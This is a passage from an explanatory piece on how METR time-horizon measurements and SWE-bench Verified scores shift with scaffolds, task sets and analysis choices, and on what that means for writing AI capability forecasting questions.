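| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

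GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher scores in Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. The changes go in both directions, so a constant correction wouldn't have worked. They are also small compared with the growth in time horizon from a few minutes for GPT-4o to four and a half hours for Opus 4.5.

Replacing some of the tasks had a larger effect on the trend. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days with the old tasks and software and every 131 days with the new ones. The difference matters for a forecast. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, and a year of growth from there gives

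320 × 2^(365/165) ≈ 1,480 minutes, or 25 hours

320 × 2^(365/131) ≈ 2,210 minutes, or 37 hours

In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR employee said that each METR graph used only one version of the task set. METR later relaxed this rule for the long-term trend by keeping its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The trend line therefore mixes two sets of conditions, but the graph marks the old estimates. The long-term doubling time stayed at about 196 days.

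Changes in the analysis can matter as much as changes in the software. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Forecasts of how fast horizons grow are therefore safer than forecasts of when they will pass a particular length.

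### Which score settles a forecasting question?

A question about a benchmark can have two correct answers if it doesn't state the regime. Suppose someone had asked in 2025 whether any model would reach 80% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of February 2026. The answer is yes if developers' own scores count, since Opus 4.5 had 80.9%, but no if only scores from the uniform scaffold count, since the best of those was 76.8%.

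Referring to the official SWE-bench leaderboard wouldn't have solved the problem, because it shows results from a uniform scaffold by default but also lets visitors switch to a list of all agents. The uniform scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has also changed. The SWE-bench team warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable, partly because the two versions read the model's commands differently.

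Even when a forecasting question names an independent evaluator, the test set-up can change before the question resolves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major upgrade on February 12, 2026 changed the scaffold, the computing environment and the token limits, and that scores rose significantly. Epoch AI reran important models and shows only the new results on its default graph, which keeps the trend consistent. But anyone who had forecast Epoch AI's end-of-February score in late January would have been judged against results from a stronger set-up than the one they knew. To avoid this, question writers can specify the scaffold version, the effort setting and which score counts if the evaluator changes its method.

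*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast, based on METR's measurements, of the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered her forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were hard enough for the newest models.

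METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, so the tasks can't properly test a forecast of 24 hours. A harder set of tasks could, but the same model might have a different horizon on it. METR could test models with horizons well below 16 hours on both sets to see how closely the results agree.
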